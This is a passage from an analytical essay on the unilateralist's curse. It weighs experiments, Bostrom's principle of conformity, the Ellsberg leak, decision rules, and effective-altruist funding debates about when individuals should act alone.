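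Some further evidence suggests that people respond to the rules under which they decide. Piezunka and Schilke argue in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* that an organization's decision structure both adds up its members' votes and changes how they vote, and that these two effects oppose each other. Sah and Stiglitz's formula for groups includes only the first effect, because it assumes that a member's probability of approving a project doesn't depend on how many approvals the project needs. If people become more careful when a single approval is enough, letting anyone act will do less damage than the formula implies.

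### Experiments on unilateral decisions

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse itself. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplemental ones with another 847. Some participants read scenarios and said what they would do. They included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, all people whose work can involve decisions of this kind. Lay participants also played games for money. In every case, everyone who could force an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. (Lewis and colleagues introduce the problem with a team that synthesized the horsepox virus and published its genome, which other researchers might have held back.)

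The games have the advantage that the best strategy is known exactly. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of them, sets out the rules. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player chooses B, in which case all must open B. Each player privately receives a hint pointing to one of the boxes and the probability that the hint is right, from 51 to 100 per cent. The player commits to a minimum probability and chooses B only if a hint pointing to B meets it.

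A rational player again considers the case where nobody else has chosen B. If the hints' strengths are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, and all n players require the same confidence t, a player whose hint is exactly that strong breaks even when

t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(n − 1) = 1

For two players, t is exactly two-thirds. The table gives t for larger groups and how often the group makes each kind of mistake. The columns on wrongly opening B cover rounds where the prize is in A, and the last column covers rounds where it is in B.

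| Players | Confidence needed | Wrongly open B, acting on any hint | Wrongly open B, at the confidence needed | Miss a prize in B, at the confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 74% | 58% | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 82% | 76% | 16% | 13% |
| 10 | 89% | 94% | 12% | 9% |

A person who always wants to be 75 per cent sure before opening B is about as cautious as they should be in a group of three. But in a group of ten such people, at least one will wrongly open B almost half the time.

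Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies across their studies. People often act when their own information makes the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others may know more. This is the model's naive rule, or close to it. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stops them from doing something that looks worthwhile. The first tendency is usually stronger, so overall people force events on others too often. The fear of responsibility reduces the problem when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

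A rational actor and a person afraid of blame both hesitate to be the only one to act, but for different reasons. The rational actor's reason gets stronger as the number of potential actors grows, because nine others choosing not to act is stronger evidence against acting than one other doing so. If fear of blame restrains people mainly in small groups, it gives the least protection in large groups, where the threshold for acting should be highest.

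The games also help separate these motives. In Baldava's version, the prize is worth either one cent or one dollar, but the best threshold is the same for both because the group wins the same amount whichever box holds the prize. A player who becomes more cautious when the prize is larger must therefore be responding to something other than what they can infer from others' silence. Outside the laboratory, higher stakes can be a good reason for more caution, since mistakenly releasing a virus does far more harm than mistakenly delaying.

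The fear of responsibility is probably also what a game like this reproduces worst. Losing strangers a dollar is mildly embarrassing, but a scientist whose paper helps start an epidemic could lose her career and have to live with the deaths. The balance Lewis and colleagues found might shift towards caution in such a case. It could also shift the other way, since a person who believes publication will save thousands of lives may feel just as responsible for staying silent.

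The professionals answered questions about more realistic decisions, but the decisions were still hypothetical. A doctor who chooses to act in a scenario might in practice talk to a colleague first or run into a hospital rule. Scenarios also tell participants that other people could act and that they all want the same thing. Real actors often have to work this out for themselves. Some won't realize that anyone else is considering the same step, and others will assume that those who disagree with them have bad motives. The experiments may therefore miss some of the most common mistakes.

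A more basic difficulty is that experiments mostly measure average behavior, while the curse depends on whoever is boldest. If several thousand laboratories could carry out a dangerous procedure, whether anyone does so depends on a few unusual people who might never appear in a sample of a few hundred. The studies give good reason to think that ordinary, well-meaning people act too readily, but it is much harder to find out how readily the most confident person in a profession would act.

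### Deciding together

If people avoid acting partly because they don't want to carry the blame alone, sharing the decision might make them bolder. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who keeps a record that her colleagues confirmed a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the record helps protect her against both regret and a malpractice charge. On this view, requiring unilateral actors to find a partner could remove one of the few things that hold them back.

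Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Are More Libertarian than Individuals*, found the opposite for a different kind of decision. Their participants, mostly students, could restrict the choices of a person who would take part later. In one task, that person would choose between payments at different times, such as €5 today and €1 in six months, or nothing today and €15 in six months. In the other, the person would divide money between themselves and a charity that funds cuts in carbon emissions. Participants could remove any options they thought the person should not have, as long as at least one remained, or keep an option and only advise against it.

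Of these participants, 111 decided alone and 192 worked in pairs, discussing the decision by online chat until they agreed. Across the two tasks, individuals removed at least one option 51 per cent of the time, and pairs 26 per cent. The gap was widest for the payments over time, where 40 per cent of individuals intervened but only 11 per cent of pairs.

Everyone had first made the same decisions alone, so Doerrenberg and colleagues could compare each pair's choice with its members' earlier choices. When neither member had intervened alone, the pair left all the options open 96 per cent of the time. When both had, the pair intervened only 68 per cent of the time. When only one had, the pair intervened 26 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if each side won equally often.

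A wish to avoid argument doesn't fully explain the pairs' choices. They had to agree on something in any case, and they were more likely than individuals to advise against options without removing any. In the chat logs, people were already proposing fewer interventions at the start of the discussion, before anyone could persuade them. In a follow-up experiment, individuals who had to announce their decisions to other participants also intervened less than those who decided in private. Having an audience therefore seems to explain at least part of the difference.

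This suggests that a would-be unilateralist who has to explain the plan to even one other person may hold back for reasons unrelated to probability. The evidence is indirect, though. Taking an option away from a stranger obviously interferes with their freedom, whereas publishing a paper or releasing a product may not feel like interference at all. The tasks also had no hidden right answer. Participants differed in how acceptable they found it to overrule a person's choice, so the pairs' restraint cannot count as better judgment the way fewer wrongly opened boxes would.

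## Deferring to the group, and what deference would have cost in the past

Talking before acting can make people hesitate, but it also lets them compare their evidence, take a vote, or agree to leave the decision to one person. Bostrom and colleagues group these under the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or spoil the initiative alone, "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means before anyone knows how the initiative will turn out, and the calculation assumes that everyone else in the situation follows the principle too.

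The principle of conformity requires less deference than its name suggests. An actor can comply without agreeing with the group, or even finding out what the group thinks. Someone who privately raises their threshold for acting, as a rational actor would, already complies. The principle is also a matter of degree, so people may still act alone, but less often.

### Sharing evidence, adjusting beliefs and deferring

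The most direct way to comply is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, which Bostrom and colleagues call collective deliberation. If this works completely, the five actors reach a joint estimate. In the model, this is the average of their individual estimates, so their independent errors partly cancel out. But sharing takes time and money, and the actors may not know of one another's existence. Sometimes sharing is itself dangerous. The scientists who made an airborne form of HIV cannot ask every other virologist whether to reveal it without revealing it. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

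Actors who cannot talk can instead lower their estimates to allow for the others' silence, which has the same effect as raising their thresholds. Bostrom and colleagues call this the meta-rationality model.

Moral deference changes only what people do. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist can remain certain that publishing a paper would save lives, and continue to argue for it, but still withhold the paper because the group has decided against publication.

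Deferring is hard on her, since she believes she is letting people die. Bostrom and colleagues offer two ways to justify it. Rule consequentialists, who think an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, can treat deference as a moral duty. People with other moral theories can treat it as practical advice, because someone who sometimes misjudges the common good may serve it better by deferring than by trusting their own estimate. The practical advice is less convincing for a person who has good grounds to think they judge better than their colleagues, but overconfident people also think they have such grounds.

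### Whom to defer to

The simplest rule is to follow the laws or customs that already discourage people from acting alone, provided the curse would disappear if everyone followed them. In the early 2000s, after some people worried that two studies could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice on whether to publish them. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped.

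Bostrom and colleagues think a rule like this could win acceptance fairly easily, because people mostly accept the institutions already. The rule fails where no suitable institution exists. Many international questions have no relevant law, and if everyone obeys their own country's law, the most permissive country's law determines what can be done to the whole world. An existing institution may also be biased.

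The actors can then create their own procedure. Bostrom and colleagues propose that they press for a majority vote among everyone capable of undertaking the initiative, accept the result, and urge the others to accept it too. Whether anyone else should have a vote is a separate problem. Groups can also decide by consensus, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA.

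Actors who cannot communicate can imagine a vote and go ahead only if they think a majority would be in favour. They can also follow a rule that picks one person, such as the toy rule that the tallest decides. Bostrom and colleagues do not commit to any of these. They expect the best norm to be a mixture that depends on existing laws, whether the actors can communicate, and how hard it would be for them to coordinate.

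### How the rules compare

The table shows results for five actors whose errors follow the standard bell curve. The last column is the average gain per initiative if good initiatives (worth +1) and bad ones (worth −1) are equally common. A group that never made a mistake would gain 0.50.

| Rule | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) missed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
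| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | under 0.1% | 0.21 |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 0.43 |
| One fixed person decides | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Pooled estimates | 1% | 1% | 0.49 |
| All must agree | under 0.1% | 58% | 0.21 |

Letting the tallest person decide removes the group's bias towards action but ignores what the other four know. Bostrom and colleagues rate this rule nearly as good as the private thresholds, although twice as many initiatives worth −1 go ahead under it.

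A majority vote uses everybody's judgment. The group acts only if at least three of the five estimates are above zero, so one wildly optimistic member cannot decide the outcome alone. Pooling the estimates does slightly better because it also takes account of how strongly each person leans. But people can vote without explaining their reasons, which is useful when those reasons are dangerous to share.

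Requiring everyone to agree does as badly as letting anyone act, except that the group fails to act when it should instead of acting when it shouldn't. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* notes that theory and experiments have both found unanimity a poor way to combine members' knowledge, yet committees that decide on society's behalf often use it. The paper argues that unanimity can be useful when members have a personal stake in how they vote. In the unilateralist's curse model no member has such a stake, so a group that wants to be more cautious than a simple majority would do better to require four votes out of five than all five.

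The table has no row for the imagined vote because its results depend on how well each actor can judge the others' estimates. Suppose good and bad initiatives are equally common and an actor knows only their own estimate. If that estimate is positive, it is evidence that the others' estimates are positive too, so the actor will expect a majority in favour and go ahead, as a naive actor would. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the rule restrains the keenest actors provided they realize they are unusually optimistic.

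Even actors who know their colleagues fairly well still face much of the problem. Suppose each of the five predicts the majority's verdict correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. An initiative worth −1 then goes ahead about 43 per cent of the time, because a single wrong prediction is enough to launch it. Each would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time for the imagined vote to stop as many of these initiatives as the tallest-decides rule does. An actor who can ask even a few colleagues should probably do that instead of imagining their answers.

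All these rules also work less well if some people ignore them. If one of the five disregards the majority vote and follows their own estimate, the harmful initiative goes ahead about 17 per cent of the time. If two do, it goes ahead almost 30 per cent of the time. A vote therefore helps little unless the group can persuade or compel its boldest members to respect the result.

Shared errors do similar damage. If half of the variation in the actors' errors comes from a common source, a group that pools its estimates will still go ahead with an initiative worth −1 about 10 per cent of the time. This is a practical reason for the "defy in thought" half of the slogan. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, model scientists who, other things being equal, prefer to do what their neighbours do, and point out that such pressures affect how well scientists achieve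 their aims as inquirers. A group whose members adopt each other's opinions before voting has fewer independent judgments. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* summarises the advice as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and worries that people who fear the curse will discourage the independent thinking that makes a group's verdict useful.

### Daniel Ellsberg and the vote of his peers

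Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that such rules might have prevented a good deal of progress if people had always followed them. They write that when one tries to "backtest" the principle on history, it is not at all clear that it would have done more good than harm. Mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as progress, and most of their contemporaries would have voted against them.

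Bostrom and colleagues used Galileo as their example in the 2013 working paper. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they admit is embarrassing. In a note, they add that Galileo may not have been in a true unilateralist situation, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. The 2016 version leaves Galileo out and uses Daniel Ellsberg as the example instead.

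In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), 36 analysts eventually worked on it, half of them serving military officers. The history filled 47 volumes, and only 15 sets existed. Ellsberg had been one of the analysts for a few months. In October 1969 he began smuggling a set out of RAND, the defence research centre where he worked, carrying a batch at a time in his briefcase. He copied each batch at night with a former colleague, Anthony Russo, and took it back in the morning. *The New York Times* started publishing extracts in June 1971.

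Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the Pentagon Papers did not think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among these people, he would have had to conclude that he should keep quiet.

But the others' silence is weak evidence of how they would have voted. Ellsberg reckoned that he faced up to 115 years in prison, and a colleague who favoured publication could have stayed silent to avoid that risk. *Whistleblowing Is Not Just Leaking* (Snowden, 2016) describes people who stay at their desks, see what the whistleblower saw and "comply in silence". Snowden, who leaked documents on American surveillance in 2013, is not a neutral witness, but his description doesn't suggest that these people had weighed the public interest and decided against disclosure. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, saying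 that most of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in the conduct the papers exposed. If that is right, the assumption that everyone was pursuing the common good also fails.

The 36 analysts might therefore have voted differently in a secret ballot than their behaviour suggested. The case shows how easily someone guessing how colleagues would vote could mistake their fear for disagreement, but nobody held a ballot, so it doesn't establish that a vote of his peers would have stopped Ellsberg.

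If a colleague is too frightened to act, the threshold model can allow for this by treating them as someone who has never considered the initiative. The more frightened a person's colleagues are, the less their inaction should count as evidence against the initiative.

Deferring to existing institutions would have gone badly in a different way with the Pentagon Papers, because their classification largely reflected two officials' wish to avoid trouble with the White House. Morton Halperin and Leslie Gelb, who ran the study, classified it "Top Secret—Sensitive". "Sensitive" was not part of the official system, and they added it to signal that disclosure could be embarrassing. Halperin later said the secrecy was also meant to keep President Johnson's national security adviser from hearing of the study and having it cancelled. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case for stopping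 publication, said in 1989 that he saw no trace of a threat to national security in what the newspapers had printed.

Ellsberg tried the institutions first. He offered the papers to Henry Kissinger and to Senators William Fulbright and George McGovern, among others, but no one took up the offer. In NPR's *Pentagon Papers Leaker Daniel Ellsberg Praises Snowden, Manning* (2013), he said that he "did it the wrong way" by going through proper channels. About twenty months passed between the first night of copying and the first newspaper article, and the war continued throughout. When harm is already under way, consultation gives it more time to continue, and the simple model leaves this out.

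It also leaves out the option of doing less. Ellsberg held back four volumes on diplomacy so that nobody could accuse him of harming the peace negotiations. An actor who doubts an initiative can often scale it down, which may be more useful than setting a precise threshold for carrying out all of it.

The final decision to publish was not Ellsberg's alone either. The Intercept (2023) reports that Neil Sheehan, the *Times* reporter who received the papers, copied them secretly. Sheehan told Ellsberg that the newspaper had not decided whether it was interested, although he and his colleagues were already drafting articles. Ellsberg learned the truth from someone else at the paper the day before publication. The editors went ahead despite warnings from their lawyers.

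The newspapers fit the definition of a unilateralist situation better than Ellsberg does. A court ordered the *Times* to stop after three instalments, and *The Washington Post* took over. As the government obtained orders against one paper, another started, and more than a dozen others joined in. Any of them could publish regardless of what the rest decided, so stopping one achieved very little.

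The leak's benefits are also less obvious than its fame suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that it caused no significant security problem, although it might have, and that it appears to have had little or no effect on the rest of the war. Its largest consequence may have come through President Nixon's reaction. He set up a group to stop leaks. The group burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist and later broke into the Watergate building, and the cover-up of the second burglary led to Nixon's resignation. Ellsberg could not have included any of this in his estimate.

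### Counting more voters

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Ellsberg's case may seem to count against their principle because the imagined vote includes too few people. If outsiders could also have voted, many might have supported the leak.

Opinion polls give this some support. Gallup (2021) reports that 57 per cent of the Americans it polled in late June 1971 had heard of the articles. Of those, 58 per cent thought the newspapers had done the right thing and 29 per cent the wrong thing. Even among Republicans, more approved than disapproved.

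A different question could have produced a different result. In a Harris survey from the same summer, summarized in *The Polls* (1971), 70 per cent agreed that newspapers should not publish such documents if there was any doubt about violating national security. But 58 per cent also agreed that a democracy has to tell people the truth about how it got into the war. Ellsberg could have used the survey as a reason to stay silent or to leak, depending on which answer he relied on.

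The polls also came after publication, when people had some idea of what the papers contained. Before publication, outsiders could not have judged the documents without seeing them, and showing them the documents would have meant leaking them. The working paper suggests that the actor instead imagine that the outsiders know the secret, and ask what they would then want done in the real world, where it is still hidden. The Gallup respondents were in roughly that position, but Ellsberg would have had to guess their answer two years in advance. An actor who is free to choose which public to imagine can also usually find one that agrees with them.

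### Whether dissenters were usually right

The historical record may also make acting alone look better than it was. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people remember unilateral action more when it turned out well, perhaps because the successes were rarer than the failures but more extreme.

Alexander's blog post *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) provides a small check on the scientific side of this record. Alexander examined the first ten entries in a widely circulated list of scientists whom their colleagues had supposedly ridiculed and who later turned out to be right. Only about a third fitted the description. The examiners of Svante Arrhenius's doctoral thesis were unimpressed by his theory of electrolytes, for example, but leading chemists elsewhere competed to work with him. Robert Bakker, who helped persuade palaeontologists that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned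 the idea from his professor. Most of the others also had allies, and recognition usually came within about ten years.

This makes the objection from history less serious than it looks. If respected colleagues already supported many of the celebrated dissenters, a vote of their peers might have let them continue. But the check covered only ten names, all from a list of people who turned out to be right, so it can't show how many dissenters were wrong. It was also limited to theories, which other scientists can test and discard, and few of which could have harmed anyone who disagreed with them.

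The suggestion about memory also has a gap. If nine out of ten unilateral initiatives each did one unit of harm and the tenth did twenty units of good, people would remember the success and forget the failures, but the ten together would still have done more good than harm. If successes really are more extreme, they may be memorable because they matter more. To judge whether acting alone has been beneficial overall, we would need to know how many failures there were and how much harm each did, and nobody seems to have collected either figure.

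*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 post by David Hornbein, names Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as unilateralists who did a great deal of good. They deserve their reputations, but their cases are a poor test of a rule about well-meaning people who might do something irreversible. The principle of conformity covers disagreements among altruists about the common good, so it doesn't apply to Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis, or Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing at any time. Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, comes closer, but he was holding something back and would count as a spoiler.

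Bostrom and colleagues also reply, though only in the working paper, that perhaps acting alone was unwise given what people knew at the time, and humanity was lucky. A gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll can still win. They add that this would not necessarily have required centuries of repeated luck, because the bets may not have been separate. If the many decisions to press ahead with new ideas all depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well, humanity in effect placed one large bet and won it.

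That reply is logically sound, and it means a long list of successes may be weaker evidence than it appears. It is also convenient, since it could excuse almost any rule that history seems to contradict. In a similar argument among commenters on Hornbein's post, one thought independent action had been good in the past but that new technologies could now do irreversible damage. Another replied that people in every age could have said so.

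### Whether people already conform enough

The curse pushes groups towards action. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this could have brought groups closer to the right amount of action if other pressures held people back too much. Scholars of past ages, for instance, may have deferred too much to authority, and a principle of conformity would have made that problem worse. The working paper compares adopting such a principle in these conditions to putting a new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right.

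Hornbein's post makes this concession its main argument. He lists pressures that still restrain people, including instinctive conformity, loyalty to friends and groups, and punishments that range from lost promotions to execution. He adds that better ways to do things are hard to find. In his view, a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and people who want to stop something should argue from the specific harm it would do. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, had similarly suggested that humans may conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires, in which case conforming on purpose as well would be too much.

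One item on Hornbein's list supports the opposite conclusion. If improvements are hard to find, most proposed ones are probably worse than they look, so an actor needs stronger evidence before trying one.

The instinct to conform is still there. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s with 210 people recruited at the University of Bern. Each sat in a room with five others who were secretly working for the researchers, and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. When the five gave the wrong answer, the real participant also answered wrongly 33 per cent of the time. Paying participants for correct answers cut this to 25 per cent. When the questions were about political opinions, participants conformed 38 per cent of the time.

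These participants could hear what everyone else thought. In many unilateralist situations, though, the actors work separately, and someone who doesn't know that others have considered and rejected the same step feels no pressure from them. The experiment also measured what people say about lines and politics, and people may conform more or less when deciding whether to act.

The model indicates roughly how strong such pressure would have to be. Suppose the pressure stops a third of would-be actors, whether their initiative is good or bad. The chance that at least one of five people undertakes an initiative worth −1 then falls only from 58 to 43 per cent. To reduce that chance to 16 per cent, the risk from a single actor, the pressure would have to stop about 79 per cent of would-be actors. The group would then miss 37 per cent of good initiatives worth +1. Private thresholds are far better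 both at preventing bad initiatives and at letting good ones through.

Hornbein is right that indiscriminate pressure to conform is harmful, because it stops people who have excellent evidence as readily as people who have almost none. For the same reason, existing pressure is a poor substitute for thinking about the curse. A group can be too conformist and still contain one person who acts on a slightly favourable guess.

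The pressure people face also varies widely between fields. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science has become more exposed to the curse since the Enlightenment, because scientists now admire independence and win prizes for being first. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) offer some support in *Is novel research worth doing?*. They studied peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that are seldom cited together. Journals were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic. However, citing an unusual mixture of journals is much less defiant than opposing one's whole profession, and the study could not include work that nobody dared to submit.

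Among people who know government secrets, by contrast, the fear of punishment seems to outweigh the curse, and a principle that made them still more reluctant to leak could easily do harm. Ellsberg told Index on Censorship (2021) that there ought to be a disclosure on the scale of the Pentagon Papers at least once a year, but that the next one took 39 years, until Chelsea Manning leaked American diplomatic cables. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody knows how many equally important secrets there were to leak. But if even a small fraction of the people with access had been willing to leak whenever they thought it right, such leaks would surely have happened more often.

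Ellsberg himself didn't want every secret published. In the same NPR interview, he said the government should keep some things secret, such as its surveillance of suspected terrorists, but complained that people discuss the risks of openness and ignore those of silence and lies. Hornbein similarly recommends comparing the specific harms.

That advice works less well when the harms are uncertain. Hornbein says that where caution is especially necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. One of Bostrom and colleagues' own examples is an exception. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They understood that the article might help other countries build the bomb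 but judged that the benefits were greater. An argument about specific harms would hardly have stopped them, since they had already weighed those harms, but a reason to doubt their own judgment might have.

### When extra caution is worth having

Hornbein focuses mainly on what stops people before they act, while Armstrong focuses more on what happens if they act and turn out to be wrong. He mentions an argument in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, that a society's institutions contain a collective wisdom about what tends to go wrong. Even someone who doesn't fully accept that argument, he says, can see that institutions adapt to past problems. Where they have adapted, individuals don't need to be perfectly rational.

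Armstrong expects the curse to matter most with small risks of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he names future artificial intelligence as a case that combines all three. Institutions have had little chance to learn how to handle such cases. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them defended their work by citing the usual internal reviews and making general arguments about the value of knowledge. Armstrong sees no reason to think that tools designed for ordinary research can cope with a small chance of a pandemic. Where companies know that a regulator is corrupt or captured by the industry, he thinks they have to take over some of its responsibility themselves. A small company has less need to worry than a large one, because governments can more easily regulate its product away afterwards.

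This is a more useful guide than a general rule favouring conformity, but it raises a problem for one of the deference rules. People can defer to good institutions where they exist, but there the curse is mostly under control already. In Armstrong's three areas there is often no suitable institution. Actors there have to organize a vote, share what they know or raise their own thresholds, each of which takes more effort and more honesty about their own fallibility than obeying a law.

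His list also includes little about fear. Publishing a secret is often irreversible, and no regulator can recall it, so by Armstrong's reasoning a potential leaker should be especially careful, while by Hornbein's reasoning potential leakers are already too careful. Both can be right about the same person. Possible harm to informants or peace talks is a good reason to hold documents back, as Ellsberg did with four volumes. Colleagues' silence is a much weaker reason when they would go to prison for speaking.

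Bostrom and colleagues accept that the case for their principle is decisive only where the curse is stronger than whatever already holds people back. They give no way to measure either, but an actor can often compare the two roughly by asking what a colleague who favoured the initiative would have done. Suppose a laboratory could publish a risky method tomorrow, twenty others could have published it last year, and the first to publish would win a prize. If none of the twenty has published, they probably saw a problem, and the laboratory should find out what it was before going ahead. If publishing would instead have ended their researchers' careers, their silence is much weaker evidence about the method. The laboratory then has to judge the danger mainly on other evidence, preferably with help from someone who can speak without fear of losing a job.

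## How effective altruists use the argument among themselves

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. They have turned the unilateralist's curse into advice for one another. The EA Forum wiki's entry *Unilateralist's curse* recommends much the same remedies as Bostrom and colleagues: deciding together, deliberating before anyone acts, or deferring to the group.

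*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, tells readers to consider the judgment of the rest of their field and not to act alone when most of the field would disagree. 80,000 Hours worries most about "fragile fields", which have no established reputation, little expert agreement and poor feedback on whether the work is succeeding. It considers global health relatively safe to work on and thinks AI policy may be the riskiest of the areas it recommends.

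Another explanation written for members advises anyone considering acting alone to find out why nobody else has acted. Others may have seen a danger, but they may also never have thought of the idea, or may like it and be busy with something else. In the last two cases, their inaction isn't evidence against the idea. Someone who can't ask anyone should set a higher bar for acting. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes this as demanding more confidence and a larger expected benefit than usual, and accepting less risk.

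The argument assumes that everyone has the same goal, which is closer to true of effective altruists than of most groups. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that most effective altruists joined the community because they already had similar ideas of the common good. They also feel some pressure to assume that other members act in good faith. Still, they disagree about how much weight to give animals, future generations and people alive today, so some of their disputes about projects come from differences in values.

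### One funder or many

The norm matters a good deal for grants, because one funder can launch a project that every other funder has refused. When effective altruists discussed pooling donations in a few centrally managed funds, one of them saw an advantage in having fewer funders, since bad projects would be less likely to get funded. The same person worried that people whose projects were rejected by the funds would have nowhere else to apply.

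A critic replied that the model doesn't apply to donations. In the model, an initiative either happens or doesn't, and a second person undertaking it adds nothing. But a project can receive more or less funding, and many donors can usefully contribute to it, so they are as likely to give too little as too much.

The critic is right about projects whose effects grow in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a project would be worth −1, and ten funders can each supply a tenth of its budget. If their errors in estimating its value follow the standard bell curve, each funds it 16 per cent of the time. On average the project then receives 16 per cent of its budget, the same as if one funder held all the money.

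But many projects need a minimum sum to start, and money beyond that matters less. If a tenth of the budget is enough, the harmful project starts 82 per cent of the time. If it needs money from three of the ten funders, it starts 20 per cent of the time, and if it needs five, about 1 per cent. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) similarly criticise the movement for wrongly assuming, when it assesses charities, that benefits and harms always vary smoothly with the amount given. A clumsy publicity campaign can damage a field's reputation on a very small budget, so the original worry still applies almost fully to projects like that.

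A defender of centralized funding offered a different example. One charity visibly does 1 unit of good per dollar. A hundred others do only 0.1 units per dollar but are hard to evaluate, and each donor estimates their value independently. Donors who pick whichever charity looks best will often pick a weak one they have overrated. If a typical error multiplies or divides the true value by 2.7, about two-thirds of donors will make this mistake, but if it only doubles or halves the value, about 4 per cent will. The critic answered that this is the "optimizer's curse", which affects a lone donor too. That is correct, and a lone donor can reduce the problem by trusting uncertain estimates less, but donors who pooled their estimates would still choose better.

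None of this requires a single funder. One commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* calls the curse only a "pro tanto" reason against dispersed funding, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, because a central funder also rejects projects it should have supported. Other commenters suggest that a central team could screen out clearly harmful projects and let donors choose among the rest, or that funders could tell applicants frankly when a project looks dangerous. Frankness is useful because a determined applicant can often find money outside the movement.

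Funders can get some of the benefits of centralization by talking to one another, but talking has drawbacks. A grant-maker at one fund described donors who backed projects because they were confident that the fund would too, though it had already rejected some of those projects. The grant-maker said that funds often keep their reasons for rejecting projects private because they may have received information in confidence, writing up a rejection takes time, and public criticism could discourage good applicants.

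How much this matters depends on how harmful the worst projects are. Another participant in that discussion compared two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, so funding everything gains 600 units. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each but three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding everything loses 1,000 units. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* favours adding grant-makers in areas such as global health and farm animal welfare but not in AI safety or biosecurity, which seems a sensible compromise. Where a cheap project could do lasting damage, a new funder should at least ask which other funders have already turned it down.

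### When anyone can object

In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) argued that effective altruists were generally too cautious. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, was writing when it suddenly had far more money to spend. He warned of a "bureaucrat's curse", a term he credits to Nick Beckstead, in which everyone can veto everyone else's actions, so the most pessimistic person decides.

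This is the spoiler case again, except that the veto among effective altruists is informal, unlike the Security Council's. A person asks for feedback on a plan, one adviser objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible even when it would be right. MacAskill says he has seen something close to this happen. He says he has also seen people use the idea of unilateralism to argue against competition, as if every organization in the movement should be a monopoly.

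In the model, the outcome depends heavily on how the planner responds to objections. Suppose someone planning a good project, worth +1, consults ten people who judge independently. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of them will wrongly object. If the planner drops the project only when two or more people object, it is still dropped 49 per cent of the time. If the planner requires six objections, the good project is dropped about once in 500 times, and a bad project worth −1 still goes ahead only about 1 per cent of the time.

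MacAskill recommends following the median view, which amounts to a majority vote, since the median estimate is above zero when most estimates are. 80,000 Hours also asks what most of a field thinks, so neither gives a lone objector a veto. But one adviser in ten may know that a similar campaign has already failed, and that fact should outweigh nine favourable guesses. The planner therefore needs to hear the reasons for an objection before deciding how much it counts.

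The norm may also restrain the wrong people. 80,000 Hours expects the cautious readers who least need its warnings to take them most seriously. MacAskill writes that the harmful projects he had heard of tended to be power grabs, or to come from people who didn't care what others thought. If that is typical, the advice mainly stops careful people from doing good things, while the boldest actors, whose decisions produce the curse, carry on as before.

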